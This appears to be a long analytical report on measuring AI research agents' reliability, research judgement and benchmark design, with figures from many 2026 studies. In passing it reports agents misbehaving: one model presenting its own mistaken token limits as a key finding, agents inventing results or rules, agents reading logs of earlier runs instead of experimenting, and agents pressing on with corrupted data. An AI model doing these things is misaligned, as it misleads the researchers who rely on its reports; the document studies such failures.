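| Predictability: confidence that matches results | Asked the agent for its confidence after each task | Better calibration, but mixed results in telling successes from failures |
| Safety: few and minor violations of rules | Had a language model search the records for violations | Fewer violations, though rare serious ones remain |

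The team scores the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that passed. With five runs, five passes or five failures score 1, four passes score 0.36, and three passes score 0.04. The steady agent from the earlier example would score 1. The erratic agent would score close to 0 over many runs, but would average about 0.2 with only five, because on some tasks all or nearly all the runs would have the same result by chance.

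An agent that always fails also scores 1 for consistency of outcomes, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. On Princeton's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate of the 15 agents passes 16.7% of its runs but ranks fifth for consistency.

Predictability also has two parts, calibration and discrimination, and an agent can do well on one but not the other. An agent that states 70% confidence on every task and passes 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which tasks it failed. Discrimination, which has a different meaning here than in item response theory, is how often a successful run has higher confidence than a failed one. Guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, at 80.0%, scores only 0.54 on discrimination, and the best score is 0.75.

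Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench, the customer-service test, and almost absent on GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

The overall reliability score has less room to rise than accuracy, which explains part of the contrast between them. The score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and most agents already score above 0.9 on robustness. The trends in the separate measures are more informative, especially the lack of progress in consistency.

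These trends may not carry over to research, because neither benchmark consists of scientific tasks. The team used one scaffold per benchmark and, on τ-bench, only 26 airline tasks without known errors. They also set temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero where possible, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent.

The newest models on the dashboard in late November 2026 were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it does not cover models released that autumn. Princeton also corrected two problems in the earlier results. The original formula gave zero to every task with mixed outcomes, and some agents could find GAIA's answers in their input files or online. After these corrections, the team still found that reliability lagged behind accuracy.

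### Repeated and altered biology tasks

*BioAgent Bench* comes closer to laboratory work, with ten tasks such as identifying the microbes in a sample or finding the gene variant behind a disease. In single runs, GPT-5.2 completed more than 90% of the required steps. *BioAgent Bench* also ran GPT-5.2 three or four times on nine of the tasks and compared the results with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two lists share by the number that appear in either. For the mouse study, the index would be 0.90 if all 371 of an agent's genes were among the paper's 412.

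The paper gives an average index of 0.43, but its nine published values average 0.48. The lower figure seems to include a zero for the task without repeated runs. Neither average describes a typical task, because three tasks had an index of at least 0.98 and four were below 0.2.

The results varied most where the question left the method open. The three repeated tasks with a clear right answer had an average index of 0.89, and the other six averaged 0.28. One of those six, a gene-activity task built around DESeq2, was an exception at 0.98. *BioAgent Bench* therefore shows stability most clearly where the method or the answer leaves the agent little choice, and an agent that finishes an analysis may not get the same result again.

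The team also altered the tasks in three ways:

- **Corrupted files.** The agent noticed the damage in seven of ten tasks, but in at least four of those seven it carried on anyway. In the search for a cystic fibrosis variant, it overlooked scrambled sample information and reported a wrong result.
- **Decoy files.** The agent used irrelevant data in two of ten tasks. Besides the extra organism, it chose a database of viruses for a task that needed one of bacteria.
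- **Padded instructions.** Adding related but unnecessary text reduced the share of completed steps by 28 percentage points on average. Three tasks fell from full completion to none, while another rose by 75 points.

Each of these tests used one run per task, so ordinary variation between runs could explain some of the changes. The 75-point rise is hard to explain as a benefit of longer instructions. The evidence that the agent checked files poorly is stronger, because the team read its commands and could see which files it used. Unlike the Princeton team, none of the three tests made the tools themselves fail.

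### Many analyses of one dataset

Repeated analyses can disagree because agents choose different measures. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading records for a US stock fund and asked six questions, including how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variation in the answers. Both answers can be right because the question did not specify the unit.

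Agents that use one company's models can also agree because they choose the same method. Of the 35 agents that used OpenAI models, 34 counted shares rather than dollars, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The middle half of the OpenAI agents' answers spanned 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. A scientist who saw only the OpenAI runs could mistake this agreement for certainty, even though measuring in dollars reverses the answer.

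Peer review by other agents barely changed the spread. When Gao and Xiao showed agents the five top-rated reports, many switched methods, but mostly by imitation. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

Specifying the quantity to estimate reduces this ambiguity but doesn't remove the disagreement. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu specified it for three datasets in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) and collected 4,946 runs. A model that audited the runs rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results. In the accepted analyses of television news and political views, agents still disagreed about the direction of the effect. They had chosen different control variables, statistical methods and ways of combining survey years.

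An agent's conclusions also depend on its instructions. Bertran and colleagues found that agents found support for a hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often when strongly encouraged to do so than when told that the hypothesis was implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible made only a modest difference.

Agreement between repeated runs doesn't show that their answers are right. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Chang Liu (2026) asked agents to judge whether they could forecast simulated stock returns better than the historical average. Of 110 samples with no signal, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly said it could in 34%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 16% and GPT-6.1 Terra in 44%. A conventional statistical test gave a false positive in 8%.

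Liu ran the agents three times on 20 of these samples. All three verdicts matched in 80% of the samples for Opus 5.5, 85% for Sol and 70% for Terra. If each Opus verdict independently had a 34% chance of being a false claim, all three would match only about a third of the time. The same accidental patterns in the data therefore probably mislead the agent on every run, so repeating the analysis would not expose those errors.

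These newer models were also sensitive to a single sentence about earlier research. Opus 5.5 reported in 32% of samples that it could beat the average when the sentence was sceptical, and in 61% when it was optimistic. Terra's figures were 34% and 87%. This effect is larger than the one Bertran and colleagues found from calling a hypothesis plausible. A careful analyst might reasonably give weight to earlier research when the data are weak, but the optimistic sentence also increased false claims in samples with no signal.

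Human analysts also disagree. In one study, 29 teams used the same data to ask whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) reports that 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the agents' analyses concluded that they do. The agents' conclusions clustered around a moderate yes and a weak no, while the humans' conclusions were more evenly spread.

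A single report rarely reveals how much its conclusion depends on the analyst's choices. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, got opposing conclusions from the same data by giving agents different personas. Most human reviewers still accepted 78% of the reports. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, found that conclusions could change even at temperature zero, and recommend repeated independent runs as standard practice. Using models from several companies would also help expose shared habits.

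### When a weaker agent is the better choice

A scientist who cannot check every result may prefer a slightly weaker agent that flags its own failures. Suppose a strong agent gets 90 of 100 analyses right but flags none of its errors. A weaker agent gets 80 right and flags 20 results as doubtful, including 15 of its 20 errors. If the scientist has time to check 20 results, checking a random sample of the strong agent's work will catch about two errors and leave about eight undetected. Checking the weaker agent's flagged results will leave five undetected.

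The better choice depends on how much time is lost to an undetected error. The table shows the lowest total time lost to checks and undetected errors for each agent over 100 analyses, assuming that a check takes one day and always catches an error.

| Cost of an undetected error | Strong agent | Weaker agent with flags |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 20 days, checking nothing | 30 days, checking flagged results |
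| 8 days | 80 days, checking nothing | 60 days, checking flagged results |
| 20 days | 100 days, checking everything | 100 days, checking everything |

The weaker agent takes less of the scientist's time when an undetected error wastes between 4 and 16 days. Below that range, the strong agent's ten unchecked errors waste less time than the weaker agent's 20 checks and five remaining errors. Above it, the scientist should check everything, and the strong agent is better because it leaves fewer errors to correct. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when nobody reviews its work.

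The weaker agent in this example recognises its failures better than any agent on the Princeton dashboard. Its flags give it a discrimination score of 0.84, compared with the dashboard's best of 0.75. On CORE-Bench, agents' confidence identified failures no better than chance. In the stock-return study, the probabilities that agents attached to their forecasts added almost no information to their yes-or-no verdicts. Before choosing a less accurate agent for its flags, a scientist should test the flags on tasks with known answers.

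Flags are also of little use when a program can check every result, as with a formal proof or a faster simulation. The scientist can then run an inconsistent agent several times and keep a result that passes. An agent with a higher pass@k is more useful for this than a more consistent one that never solves the hardest tasks.

Making agents more cautious can also make them miss real signals. Liu told agents to claim success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no signal at the 5% significance level, after allowing for everything they had tried. False claims fell to 3% or less for all three commercial models. But in samples with a weak but real signal, the detection rate fell from 74% to 45% for Opus 5.5 and from 59% to 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol. A laboratory that can test many leads cheaply might do better with agents that aren't given this instruction.

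## What the stronger models do differently

GPT-6 Astra did far better on DISCERN than GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Common explanations for gains like this are that newer models make better use of long runs, choose better experiments, check their work more carefully, or run in better scaffolds. These explanations are hard to tell apart because companies tend to change the model, the scaffold and the budget at about the same time. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that change only one of the three.

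### Making use of long runs

To control costs, testers usually limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task, and they report a single score. In *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studied how much that score depends on the limit. AISI gave models large token budgets on benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare, and tracked how the success rate rose as the models used more tokens.

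On two software engineering benchmarks, raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks took agents at least 10 million tokens to solve, and a few of these took up to 50 million. But on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

Testers probably already see part of the software gain at the budgets they use. The institute's paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that going beyond typical published budgets helped much less in software engineering than in mathematics, academic questions and cybersecurity.

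Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. AISI studied 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures what agents can do. It compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each task with the time a skilled person would take. The relationship was a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, which means a task 60 times as long needs about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. AISI's rounded examples, thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task, suggest a steeper rise. One simulated cyberattack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

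Newer models gained more from higher token limits than older ones, which AISI and the security company Irregular had also found in earlier tests. AISI estimated models' time horizons in cybersecurity, meaning the length of task they complete 80% of the time (the usual threshold is 50%). Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to 14. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the higher limit, so a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months at the lower limit would double about every 3 months at the higher one.

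The limit can therefore affect which model looks best. Suppose a benchmark has 60 short tasks that take up to 2 million tokens and 40 long ones that take 20 million. Model A can solve 50 short tasks and 4 long ones, while model B can solve 48 short tasks and 24 long ones.

| Token limit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 50% | 48% |
| 20 million | 54% | 72% |

With the low limit, A scores higher than B, but the difference is not statistically significant. With the high limit, B leads by 18 points, well outside the margin of about 10 points for a paired comparison on 100 tasks. AISI's curves also show gaps between older and newer models widening as the limit rises. The order is most likely to reverse between models whose scores are already close, such as the leaders on BixBench3.

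In this example B can solve more of the hard tasks, which need long runs, but it doesn't use tokens more efficiently than A. The same may be true of real models. According to the technical paper, newer models improved at large budgets mainly because they solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently, while their efficiency did not improve uniformly. Saying that a stronger model "makes better use of long runs" may therefore describe its strength more than explain it. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

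Using more tokens does not by itself make an agent better. Claude Fable 5.2 leads a general index from Artificial Analysis, and *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that it used almost four times the median number of tokens, averaging 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. But on GeneBench-Pro, GPT-5.2 used more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol and did far worse. A higher usage limit also doesn't help an agent that stops early, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the shadow evaluations with more than half of its model credit unspent.

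### Choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, a set of eight open-ended AI research tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) separated choosing experiments from running them. The model being tested designs the experiments and draws conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent runs them, so a model can't do better just by being a better programmer. They also recruited 24 human experts and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard.

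Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best human expert attempt on each task. That is roughly 43 hours of computing for every 100 the expert's experiments needed. Using the best attempt on each task favours the humans, which makes the result more impressive. But eight tasks are few, and the average could come from a steady lead or from a very large lead on two or three of them.

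The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the pace was steady, the best models were less than a quarter as efficient as the best experts that December and matched them around the start of July 2026.

A test of a similar skill gave a much worse result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell a good proposal for AI safety research from a weaker one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to research questions, most of which the team derived from 93 real ones. For each question, four experienced researchers independently scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The team kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose raters reported strong confidence.

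On the TASTE benchmark, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near the 50% expected from guessing. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the benchmark can't rank the models. Even Fable 5's result, about 55 of 92, is weak evidence of skill, because coin flips would land at least that far from half about 8% of the time. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun in which three newer models did no better than Fable 5, with two near chance and one below it.

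The human figure is also less reliable than it looks. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. The procedure behind the 77% can compare the two proposals in a pair using scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search, so neither may have given a considered opinion.

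Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that models do badly when both proposals address the same question because they give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. A researcher may prefer a proposal that strays from the question but is more likely to teach them something. A consistent bias of this kind would also explain how a newer model could score below chance, although the margins of error are wide enough that bad luck could explain it too.

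Opus 5.5 can beat experts on TasteVal while models do badly on TASTE because the two tests measure different kinds of judgement. *TastyBench*, another attempt to measure research taste, distinguishes strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) from tactical taste (deciding how to approach it). TASTE mostly measures strategic taste, while TasteVal provides the problem and measures how well the model chooses an approach.

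The tests also differ in how much a model can learn during the task. In TasteVal, the result of a poor first experiment can guide the next one, whereas in TASTE the model reads two plans and must predict which is better without trying either. The Scientific Discovery Evaluation found a similar contrast in chemistry, where some models did badly on questions about metal complexes but well once a simulator scored their suggestions.

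TasteVal also measures results, while TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed. A model with good but unconventional judgement would lose points on TASTE. Whether this happens is hard to check without carrying out the proposals, but it seems unlikely to explain scores near 50%, because TASTE keeps only the pairs on which researchers felt most certain.

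TasteVal is therefore good evidence that a strong model can plan experiments efficiently towards a goal it has been given. It gives little evidence of whether the model would pick a goal worth pursuing, which is where the agents in the shadow evaluations fell short.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own staff's work. In the October round (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had about the same background material as a new employee, its own workspace, and one attempt per task, with no human help. Graders used the list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over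 to the model.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with scores of 65%. They warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In its pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

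The leading models no longer had similar scores in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Hong again found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

Whether the 17-point gap exceeds the noise depends on how much the gap varies from task to task. With 11 tasks, the 95% margin on the average gap is 2.23 × SD / √11, where SD is the standard deviation of the gaps on single tasks. (The multiplier is 2.23 instead of 1.96 because the sample is small.) The gap exceeds this margin only if SD is below about 25 points, which is possible but far from certain. On BIABench, the microscopy benchmark, scores often differed by more than 20 points between identical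 runs of the same agent. Six models also form 15 pairs, and the largest of 15 gaps is more likely to be due to luck than the gap between two models chosen in advance.

Another benchmark, GDPx, ranks the models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including biology, materials science and chip design, but finds it weak at software engineering. SemiAnalysis, the analysis firm that made the benchmark, chose fields where it expects the best models to matter most, so the mix of tasks is quite different from Epoch's.

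Both rankings could be right for their own tasks, because an average over many benchmarks can hide opposite strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index for the previous generation of models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Epoch's test gives moderate evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at the kind of work Epoch tested, but no evidence about which habit makes it better, because only the model varied.

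### Checking their own work

AISI found that extra tokens help most where an agent can test its work, for example by running code or trying an attack on a computer system. The technical paper gives more direct evidence because it varied the feedback models received. Allowing repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks in its main suite. Telling a model whether its answer was right helped most on tasks where the model could then keep searching.

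These experiments show that agents benefit from a reliable check. They don't show that stronger models are better at checking their work when nobody supplies one, as in most research. Even the best models have a poor record in that situation. In Epoch's November round, models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they would gain little from reviewing their own drafts.

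Some comparisons favour the stronger models. On DISCERN, Claude Opus 5 failed half as often as DeepSeek V4 Pro to act fully on its correct diagnoses. But GPT-6 Astra, the top scorer there, also raised many false alarms.

Much of the improvement may come from fewer basic errors, which leaves less to check. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test by Artificial Analysis in which models work through thousands of emails, meeting transcripts and data files from multi-week office projects. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks. Weaker models failed at basic execution, and the kinds of error changed as models improved. Scientific research agents show the same shift, from broken code to poor judgement.

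### The contribution of the scaffold

Scaffolds are easier to study than a model's approach to problems, because a tester can run the same model in several scaffolds. On CORE-Bench, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5.4's score by 44 points, and the best scaffold depended on the model, so part of a model's apparent strength comes from how well the scaffold suits it. The link between targeted fixes and success on CORE-Bench is only a correlation, because nobody assigned agents to fix code or to rewrite it.

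The contribution of scaffolds to progress over time is harder to measure. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete paid freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, to a standard a client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5% when the benchmark came out to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. The newer models also ran in stronger scaffolds, so the rise reflects changes in both. Running the old models in the new scaffolds would separate the two effects.

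### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI companies can also count how often agents succeed at the work their own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents independently completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring may be easier because the agent has to notice and report a problem, while inference code has to fit into a large existing system and be both correct and fast. Being able to test their work doesn't explain the gap, because that would favor inference code, which agents can run and time.

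Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the doubling since March doesn't cleanly measure how much the models improved. Suppose agents did only these two kinds of work, and their success rate on each never changed. If monitoring grew from 20% of tasks in March to 40% in October, the overall success rate would still rise from 36% to 47%. The bias could also go the other way if researchers gave agents harder work as they came to trust them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks, so the true improvement may be larger than the doubling suggests.

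Budgets may have grown as well. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in a TechRadar article on the November report, puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI's figures show that agents have become more useful on a real workload, but not how much of the improvement came from the model, the scaffold, the budget or researchers' growing skill at delegating.

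Time horizons measured on one kind of work don't necessarily apply to another. With a large budget, the best models in AISI's tests had an 80% chance of completing a cybersecurity task that takes a person 14 hours. OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. AISI's tasks are narrow and have a clear sign of success. Delegated research tasks usually have vaguer goals, and whoever delegated the task has to judge whether the result is good enough.

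### Which explanations have experimental support

The table separates what testers have shown by changing one factor from what they have only seen to go together with better results.

| Explanation | Shown by experiment | Still a correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Long runs | The same model scores higher with a larger token limit, except on some tasks such as HealthBench | Newer models gain more, perhaps only because they can solve harder tasks |
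| Choosing experiments | With a fixed coding agent, Opus 5.5 used computing more efficiently than the best expert attempts | Whether this skill explains higher scores on other research benchmarks |
| Checking work | Models do better when they receive reliable feedback | Whether stronger models check more, and whether that is why they succeed |
| Scaffold | The same model's score can change by tens of points on CORE-Bench | How much of the progress over time came from scaffolds |

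The scaffold has the strongest evidence as a cause of differences in score, but it can't explain why one model beats another in the same scaffold. Among the models' own habits, choosing experiments has the best evidence, but only from one study with eight tasks. Careful checking has the least evidence, although it would address agents' most common failures.

Researchers could test these habits more directly by dividing one project between two models. A stronger model could plan the experiments for a weaker one to run, or review the weaker one's conclusions, with the scaffold and total number of tokens held fixed. If most of the stronger model's advantage remained when it only planned, planning would be the main cause. If the advantage remained when it only reviewed, there would be experimental evidence that checking improves results, in addition to the current correlation.

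## How to rebuild a benchmark as models improve

Repairing old tasks and grading them with partial credit can recover some differences between models. But when the best models pass and fail the same tasks, only new tasks can separate them. In 2026, five teams tried to make such tasks, each relying on a different source of difficulty. That source affects what the benchmark costs and what can go wrong with it.

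### Withdrawing guidance

Benchmark designers can make a research task harder by explaining less of it. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 60 research projects in 11 fields at four levels of guidance, with the same data and scoring rules at every level. In one project, the agent gets measurements of a system that changes over space and time, and must predict how it develops. The first-level prompt supplies the governing equation and a procedure for solving it. The second gives only the type of equation and some suitable methods. The third gives only the data, the goal and the required outputs, and the fourth adds irrelevant information to these.

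The table shows the average over 18 combinations of model, scaffold and settings, and the results for two leading models. "Ultra" is a higher reasoning setting than "xhigh".

| Guidance | Average | GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra) | GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh) | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 50.91 | 71.78 | 62.75 | 72.29 |
| Method only | 29.10 | 49.57 | 42.96 | 45.80 |
| Goal and data only | 26.62 | 51.60 | 40.86 | 40.70 |
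| Goal and data, with distractions | 26.99 | 50.41 | 40.74 | 42.39 |

Opus 5 and Sol at its ultra setting score half a point apart when given the full procedure, but Sol leads by 11 points when both get only the goal and data. If the gap between them varies by about 30 points from project to project, which is a guess, the margin of error is about 8 points, so removing the procedure probably separated two models that had tied. However, Opus 5 ran each project only once, and Sol at its xhigh setting only ties with Opus 5 when the procedure is removed.

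Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents struggle mainly to turn a method into a complete procedure, because removing the procedure lowers scores by 21.8 points and then removing the method lowers them by only another 2.5. But a full procedure also specifies the choices the grader expects. In the mouse example, if the prompt named the statistical package but not the filter for inactive genes, the agent would have to guess the filter, and a sensible guess could still give the wrong count. Some of the 21.8-point drop may therefore reflect ambiguity. Reviewers reduced this risk by checking the prompts at every level. Sol also gained almost 11 points from extra reasoning on the goal-only version, which suggests that ambiguity isn't what keeps scores near 40, because more reasoning can't reveal which of two equally valid choices the reference answer used.

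The benchmark took more than 31,000 hours of human work, or about 520 hours per project. But each project provides several tests, so harder versions are already available when models master the one with full instructions.

### Regular releases

Terminal-Bench-Science, from the Terminal-Bench team, is updated in versions, like software. Version 0.1, from August 2026, has 70 tasks from the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences, selected from 920 proposals. Scientists propose tasks through an open process, and reviewers reject any that the best current models already solve easily. Later releases will add tasks and retire those that agents have saturated or that turn out to be underspecified.

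Claude Opus 5 passed 30.0% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4%, Claude Fable 5 21.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 10.5%, with three runs per task. Wang's rule gives a margin of error of about 11 points, though averaging three runs should narrow it somewhat. Opus 5 is clearly ahead of Opus 4.8, but its lead over Sol is within or close to the margin of error.

Every model tested on both benchmarks scored more than 10 points lower on Terminal-Bench-Science than on Terminal-Bench 3.0, but the maintainers report that the two distinguish between systems about equally well. Tasks are most informative about models that pass them half the time, so lowering the leaders' pass rate from 40% to 30% makes the tasks less informative about them.

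Testing on the whole set cost $4,200 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $14,200 for Fable 5. A group of 376 contributors in 22 countries writes and reviews the tasks, which costs the organisers little as long as scientists keep volunteering.

The main objection to rebuilding a benchmark is that scores from different releases may not be comparable. If reviewers always choose tasks that the current best models fail, the top score could stay around 30% for years while models improve greatly. Terminal-Bench gives each task a version number, so that testers can reuse, regrade or rerun old attempts when a task changes. This makes it possible to compare releases, but only if someone also runs older models on the new tasks.

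### Fresh questions with blocked answers

New questions also guard against leaks. Princeton University's *SciConBench* draws on Cochrane reviews, in which experts systematically summarise the evidence on a medical question. Every month, a program finds newly published reviews, turns their objectives into questions and splits their conclusions into single facts. Agents can search the web and read papers, but the scaffold blocks the review and any source that reveals its answer. The grader compares the agent's facts with the experts'. In the preprint, the best agent had an F1 score of 0.337 out of a maximum of 1.

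Blocking access to a benchmark's answers can lower scores substantially. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a test on a subset of Frontier Science tasks for which agents had access to sources containing the answers. Removing that access lowered the score by 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditors picked these tasks because of the leak, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.

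SciConBench also needs fresh questions because blocking web content can't remove what a model learned in training. But some of these questions come from reviews that update older ones, and an update may reach the same conclusion as an earlier edition in the model's training data.

The monthly updates need little human work because Cochrane's experts have already written the answers. But the new sets are small. The collection grew from about 9,110 questions at launch to 9,190 by August 2026. If the gap between two models varies by 25 points from question to question, even 80 new questions would leave a margin of error of more than 5 points.

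A more basic objection is that an agent reading the same trials may lose marks for drawing a defensible conclusion that the reviewers did not, or for adding true facts that they left out of the reference answers. Having a second team of experts answer some of the questions would show how high a competent human scores. Without that figure, nobody knows how much of the gap between 0.337 and 1 a better agent could close.

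### Beating the published code

Whereas the benchmarks above treat a published result as the best possible answer, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) treat it as the score to beat in *FrontierCS 2*. They take a computer science paper's code, delete the part that contains the paper's contribution, and ask the agent to write something better. In one task, based on a method for generating video faster, the agent's code must take at most 96% of the time the published code takes, with almost the same image quality.

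The agent has five hours and can submit a version at any time. A judge program returns a score on practice cases but hides the original code and the final test cases. The agent has no internet access, so it can't download the original code. A run passes only if the final version meets the threshold on every measure and every final test case.

This design gives some protection against memorised answers. A model that reproduced the paper's code from memory would only match its performance, which in the video task is too slow to pass. The protection is weaker if a later paper has already published a faster method.

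Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks (58%), and each of the other 11 agents passed fewer than half. If the second-best agent passed 23, the gap would be five tasks, and McNemar's test needs a gap of at least six to show a significant difference. All 12 agents failed the same 16 tasks, so Opus 5.5 passed all but four of the 32 tasks that at least one agent passed. Those 16 tasks could show improvement in future models, but they can't separate today's agents. Each agent attempted each task only once, and the ranking changes with the budget per run.

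The pass mark doesn't distinguish some of the best work from other passing work. One task is about private lookups, in which a user retrieves an entry from a database without revealing which one. Muse Wonder 1.0 found a way to replace many of the values in each reply with two checksums, short numbers from which the user can recover the missing value. This reduced the size of a lookup far more than any other passing run did. The run still counted as one pass, and GPT-6.1 Sol got a slightly higher task score with a much smaller reduction. Mang and colleagues noticed the idea only when they read the code.

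Because the authors' code sets the standard, nobody has to write reference answers, and a program does all the grading. But the choice of subjects is narrow, because this method, like graded credit for results above the reference, needs a measurable quantity such as running time or memory use.

### Simulated worlds with hidden rules

Benchmark makers who simulate a world know the right answers because they invented them. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, built five such worlds for ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research. The worlds resemble chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause-and-effect problems, but each follows about five rules that differ from those on Earth, so an agent can't succeed by remembering textbooks. It has three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to work out the rules by experiment.

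GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in any of the other worlds. The benchmark could reveal different strengths, but with about 25 rules in total, each one is worth 4 points, so a few lucky experiments could change the models' ranking.

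The scoring also overstates how well the agents do. Rowstron and Chadha run each model three times per world and keep the best result, which rewards erratic agents. They don't penalise invented rules, so an agent that finds three rules and makes up two scores the same as one that reports only the three. Overclaiming is one of the most common failures of research agents, so a version that penalised false rules would be a better test of research.

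New worlds probably take much less work to make than new research projects. The team keeps the rules secret so that they don't enter training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks. Testing a model takes up to 360 hours of running time (five worlds, three runs each). In early trials, some agents read the logs of previous runs instead of experimenting, so the team had to isolate each run.

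The main objection is that success may not carry over to a laboratory. A simulated instrument never breaks, and the agent knows there are rules to find. Rowstron and Chadha make no claim about real discovery. They also worry that if a language model helps to build a simulated world, that world may suit language models. Comparing how models rank in simulated worlds with how they rank on real projects would test both concerns, but would require far more than two families of models.

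### Time horizons

A percentage is hard to carry over from one set of tasks to another, because 50% on hard tasks may be a better result than 80% on easy ones. METR instead measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. Where it can, it pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it then tests an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which has this general form:

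P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

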